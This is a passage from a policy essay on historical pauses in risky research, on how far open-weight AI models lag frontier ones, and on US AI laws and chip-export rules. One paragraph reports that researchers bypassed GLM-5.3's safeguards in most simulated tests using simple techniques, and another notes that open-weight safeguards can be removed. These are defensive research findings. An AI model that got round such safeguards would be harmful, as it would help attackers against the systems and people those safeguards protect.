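Large organisations have been no more willing than small ones to stop when asked. Joliot-Curie was a Nobel laureate with one of the best laboratories in France, and the insulin team that broke the rules in 1977 worked at a major university. The AI companies that ignored the 2023 letter included some of the richest in the world. But many ordinary laboratories seem to have observed the pause on recombinant DNA. He Jiankui comes closest to the lone researcher the commenter feared, but he had investors and a team.

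But people have refused to hold back for different reasons. AI developers mostly say they would slow down if their rivals did, which is easy to say when nobody is offering them a binding rule. Such a rule, or a merger, would give them that assurance. Joliot-Curie and He Jiankui disagreed with the people who wanted them to stop. Joliot-Curie thought secrecy was already pointless, and He expected the public to welcome his work, so assurances about rivals would not have changed their minds. Their cases illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which one dissenter is enough to undo a group's restraint.

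The commenter's objection is therefore too narrow about who refuses, but it still counts against voluntary schemes that depend on everyone. A government can identify a handful of large companies that won't slow down alone and pass a law that applies to them, but it may not hear of a small group until the group has published. That large companies have failed to restrain themselves is a good argument for compelling them by law, which is also easier than compelling small groups.

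### Where restraint held

| Case | Who could have gone ahead | Known refusals | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | A few teams in France and America | Joliot-Curie's team | About a month |
| Fission papers, from 1940 | American physicists | None | Until government secrecy replaced it |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small number of laboratories | None | Seven months |
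| Transmissible H5N1, 2012–13 | A small field; 39 researchers signed | None | One year |
| Gene-edited babies, 2015–18 | Perhaps hundreds of laboratories and clinics | He Jiankui | Just under three years |
| Six-month AI pause, 2023 | About half a dozen companies | All of them | It never began |
| Calls to slow AI, 2026 | The leading companies and their rivals | None outright | Short waits at Anthropic; no common limit |

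In the three cases where nobody is known to have refused, researchers gave up only a narrow part of their work. Biologists could do other experiments during the DNA pause, and physicists could keep researching fission as long as they didn't publish. Most of them knew one another, and editors or funders could notice anyone who didn't comply. AI companies are also few and well acquainted, but the 2023 letter called for them to stop improving their main product. Anthropic's 14-day wait is more like the successful pauses. It is narrow and brief, so Anthropic may well keep to it, but it will also add little time.

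The number of actors mattered less than one might expect. Hundreds of scientists could have tried to create gene-edited babies, and although none had signed an agreement, they all held back for nearly three years. Half a dozen AI companies did not hold back for even a day. Few scientists stood to gain from editing a baby, and trying would have put their careers at risk. Grace gives a similar explanation of why people don't eat sand. If a serious accident made frontier AI similarly unattractive to investors, voluntary restraint might become much easier.

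These famous cases were chosen because people still argue about them, and most come from academic biology and physics, so they can't show how often such requests succeed. Scientists leave no record when they quietly drop a dangerous idea or secretly break a pause. Soviet weapons scientists used genetic engineering in a hidden programme while biologists elsewhere were following published safety rules, so "none" in the table means only that nobody has come forward or been caught. Historians have little reason to write about requests that changed nothing, so a complete list would probably include many that researchers ignored.

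## How quickly smaller groups catch up and whether the law reaches them

If AI developers won't hold back voluntarily, governments can try to compel them, but only if officials can find them. Finding them is fairly easy while dangerous AI requires a large data centre. It gets harder as better methods and cheaper chips let smaller groups build equally capable AI. The time those groups take to catch up gives a rough idea of how long governments have.

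### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the best guide to the lag, because outsiders can use them as soon as they come out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each model's lag from the date when a public proprietary model first scored as high on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 and was 93 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

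A developer's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. If a developer published a model every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, its average lag would be 114 days.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months on average, taking every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It used a lenient test, which resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. Open-weight models were also 8 points behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced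 by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter test's result.

Unpublished tests tend to show a longer lag. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose had suggested about two months. CAISI chose its tests in advance, included two that were not public, and estimated each model's ability from which tasks it solved and how hard they were. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, also suggests that open-weight models may look strong on tests but generalise less well.

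The lag in cyberattack skills has been much the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

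| Source | Model or period | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General index | 3 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General index | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five subjects, with some private tests | 8 months |
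| AISI | GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

All these estimates compare open-weight models with models that the leading companies have released. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they use only internally, so their true lead is longer.

### What one person can run

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions in December 2024, and by July 2025 an LG model small enough for one card scored 74%. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be longer. The estimate is more than a year old, and a single card would be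 slow at the long agentic tasks that the best models now do.

Training a model takes far more computation than running one. An RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, running at 40% of its top speed would need about nine months to repeat the training of GPT-2 and about 8,000 years for GPT-4. Individuals therefore catch up mostly by downloading models published by companies with data centres. For now, a government that wanted to keep a dangerous model from individuals would have to influence perhaps a few dozen developers, although many of them are in China.

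People without suitable hardware can pay to use a model over the internet, which is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two. The study attributes the fall to competition, better hardware and better algorithms, with algorithms alone contributing about a factor of three. Epoch AI found that prices fell unevenly across tasks, so the average rate may not hold for any one dangerous task.

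### Why followers catch up

Algorithmic progress lets followers reach an existing level of capability with less compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148, and the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute to train as GPT-5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

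A rough calculation shows how long small groups might remain unable to train a powerful model. Several laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. A machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about 10²³ operations in a year, so it would take about 1,000 years to reach the threshold. If methods became three times as efficient every year, the same machine could train an equally capable model in one year by about 2033. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a range of twofold to sixfold for the annual gain, which would put the date between 2030 and 2036. Faster chips would make the date earlier, but it would be later if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some of the largest gains appear only at large scale.

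Followers also save money by reading published research and by distillation. In January 2025, researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere trained an Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Its score on the graduate science questions rose from a little under 50% to about 60%, and the training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Alibaba and Google had already paid to train the original models, so the cost of distillation is a poor guide to the cost of first creating a capability.

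American companies say Chinese rivals distil their models on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. A joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why. A model trained on another's answers may learn little about subjects the questions did not cover.

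Leaks can nearly eliminate the lag. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

Some of these causes would weaken if the frontier slowed down, as Lifland and colleagues expect, but followers could still use faster chips and their own inventions. Suppose a consolidated institution stopped for a year while followers who were 8 points behind kept advancing by 14 points a year. They would catch up in about seven months. If half of their progress came from copying the frontier, they would need up to 14 months, depending on how quickly they ran out of things to copy. Nobody knows how much of their progress comes from copying, so it is hard to predict how long the institution could pause without losing its lead.

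### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek is the best-known example of an outsider catching up cheaply. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored V3 at 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older, at 95.5, on a scale where 100 was the best result of the period. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it came out. It cost about one-thirtieth as much to use as OpenAI's o1.

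Many news reports said DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. This figure came from the technical report for DeepSeek's V3 model, which multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the training took about 57 days. In 2025, DeepSeek said that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. Neither figure included salaries, and DeepSeek said the V3 figure also excluded its earlier research and experiments.

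Total spending was far higher. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost well over $1 billion, though the company used them for many projects and shared them with the hedge fund that owned it. The smaller figure is closer to what a group would pay to repeat the training if it already had the method, the data and a skilled team, while the larger one better reflects the cost of developing the method.

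DeepSeek then published its weights and described much of its method, which made both models cheaper for others to imitate. It also trained smaller models on R1's answers. One of them, small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card, matched the score OpenAI's o1-mini had achieved on the graduate science questions four months earlier. DeepSeek's success shows that a well-funded outsider can stay within several months of the frontier, but it doesn't show that a small group could. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's 2025 models were behind the best American ones.

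### Training over scattered computers

Governments can find a large training run more easily when all the chips are in one building. Several groups have shown that developers can instead train a model over the internet, using computers in different places that work separately and occasionally exchange updates. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100 chips in several countries, using about 6 × 10²² operations. In March 2026 another project, Covenant AI, announced a 72-billion-parameter model trained with about 5 × 10²³ operations.

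That is roughly an eightfold increase in 16 months, or fivefold a year, about as fast as the largest frontier training runs have been growing. Two projects are too few to establish a trend, but on these figures scattered training is not catching up with the frontier. The 2026 project's training compute was still about 1/200 of the 10²⁶ threshold and about 1/1,000 of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4.

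Both projects relied on powerful data-centre chips rather than thousands of home computers, so a government could still regulate the owners and sellers of those chips. Rules based on the size of a single data centre would be less useful.

### When old abilities are dangerous

In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown pointed out that efficiency gains give more people access to existing capabilities, but also let whoever has the most compute build something better. Large developers will therefore usually discover new dangers first. Their spending is growing quickly enough to keep them ahead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and almost $10 billion from July to September 2026.

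A short lag can hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a proprietary model only 3.4 months older. Both scored 51 on the index used, but the frontier had jumped in the meantime, and the best public model scored 60.

The leaders' head start protects other people when defenders can use it to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave selected defenders access to it. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers without access to Mythos Preview had to wait for a comparable model.

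They waited about five months. By September, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which was also good at building complete attacks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, using simple techniques that did not work on Anthropic's protected models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent tests support their concern. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

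Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

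Whether the lag is long enough therefore depends on how long the defence takes. If the lag is six months and most companies can fix a type of software flaw within three, they have time to spare. If hospitals need a year, attackers have six months to exploit the flaw there. The lag hardly matters for some dangers. If a model could guide a novice through making a deadly virus, and a vaccine would take years, the model would be just as dangerous after better ones had come out. Nobody can reliably recall an open-weight model, either. AISI notes that people can remove its safeguards, copy it, and run it where nobody is monitoring.

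A consolidated institution could lead the world in AI and still be unable to protect everyone. Brundage acknowledged this about a "CERN for AI".

### Whom the state laws cover

Most American laws on frontier AI use two thresholds, the compute used to train a model and the developer's revenue. Belfield explains that compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas officials often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A high compute threshold also spares developers of small models the paperwork. The revenue threshold reserves the heaviest duties for companies that can afford them.

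California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A frontier developer is one that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. If the company and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

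New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Both laws are mainly about disclosure, and a company could comply with them and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

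Many capable models fall below California's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of that and Kimi K2.5 about a seventeenth. Even GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, may have been below the threshold, though this estimate is speculative and might not include everything California counts. Models distilled from a stronger model can fall much further below, because the compute used for the stronger model usually doesn't count. A bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from frontier ones, if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute.

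Revenue is an even weaker guide to danger. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model when it came out. Yet CAISI reports that the model's developer, Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of the threshold. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had sold anything. A single project run by a government might have no revenue.

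Belfield expects governments to raise the compute threshold over time so that it continues to cover only a few developers. That makes sense if the newest models are always the most dangerous. But algorithmic progress steadily reduces the compute needed to reach a given dangerous ability, so a threshold meant to cover that ability would have to fall. With methods becoming three times as efficient each year, it would have to drop from 10²⁶ to about 4 × 10²³ within five years. A law may therefore need two tests, one for the largest models and one for models of any size that show a specified dangerous ability.

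### The federal proposals and the chip rule

Three proposals in Congress would go further than the state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by 4 December.

The proposals differ mainly in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest to the mandatory oversight the LessWrong commenter wanted, but most of its measures would not take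 effect for 18 months. At recent rates, open-weight models would have matched today's best public models by then, and perhaps several of their successors.

An approval rule works best on companies that want to sell their models in the United States. It is much weaker against a foreign developer that publishes weights, since Americans could download them from abroad. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways the developers did not intend. This could encourage a rich company to be careful, but a five-person group has less to lose because it could never pay for a catastrophe. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover some closed models but apparently not open-source ones so far.

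| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Begins January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks and faster incident reports |
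| Illinois's SB 315 | Begins January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Frontier developers | Evaluations, without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Resident evaluators, liability and possible speed limits |
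| Remote-access chip rule | In force since 19 November | Data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies | A licence for advanced chips |

The chip rule is the only one of these measures designed to slow foreign developers. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them use hardware they could not import. According to a second Morrison Foerster article, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. The government can enforce this through chip makers and data-centre owners, without supervising laboratories in China.

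Moonshot apparently expects the rule to slow its releases. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the time between the company's major releases could double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If Moonshot now publishes a major model every six months, each two months behind the frontier at release, it is five months behind on average and eight at worst. With a year between releases, it would be 8 months behind on average and 14 at worst. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, similarly reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

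These are predictions about a rule that is only a few weeks old, and companies affected by it have reason to exaggerate the damage. China is also making more of its own chips, and Meituan has already trained a successful model entirely on Chinese chips, so the rule might slow Chinese companies less in later years. It doesn't affect small American groups, and it restricts Chinese companies whether or not they are careful.

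### The cost of watching individuals

These measures would do little about the lone inventor who worried the LessWrong commenter. They regulate models, companies and chips, but the inventor might have only an idea and one rented machine. A government could lower the compute threshold, but it would have to lower it drastically. Training GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, 50,000 times fewer than the current threshold, and Barnett estimated that researchers limited to that much compute could still have made about half of the improvements he studied.

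At that level the law would apply to ordinary people. Anyone with a top gaming card could cross the threshold in about nine months, so officials would have to keep track of gamers, film editors and students. They would also have to know what each card was computing, because the card itself is harmless. To find out, they would have to require private computers to run software that reported to the government, or search people's homes.

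Such monitoring would produce many false alarms. Suppose officials watched a million people, ten of whom were doing dangerous work. A system that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Investigating them all would be expensive. A government could also use the system to watch journalists or political opponents.

The world would also lose useful research. Independent safety researchers mostly work with small models because they cannot afford large ones, so a very low threshold would burden them more than the companies whose models worry them. Banning open-weight models would have drawbacks too. AISI says that some kinds of safety research, including its own team's, need access to a model's weights, and that open-weight models let people keep their data private and avoid depending on a provider that might change or withdraw its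 service.

Less intrusive controls are available while training still requires a data centre. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported training run might fail to respond in time, so an auditor could learn that it was in use without seeing what it was computing. Governments could also control the materials needed to cause harm. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders for dangerous sequences whatever model the customer used, but no similar checkpoint exists for most cyberattacks.

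At present, individuals depend on models that much larger organisations train and publish. Governments can therefore achieve more than they would by monitoring everyone, and intrude far less on privacy, if they test those models for dangerous abilities before release and try to reach agreements with the countries where the developers work. Monitoring everyone would be easier to justify if a single person with a gaming graphics card could cause a catastrophe and nothing less intrusive would prevent it.
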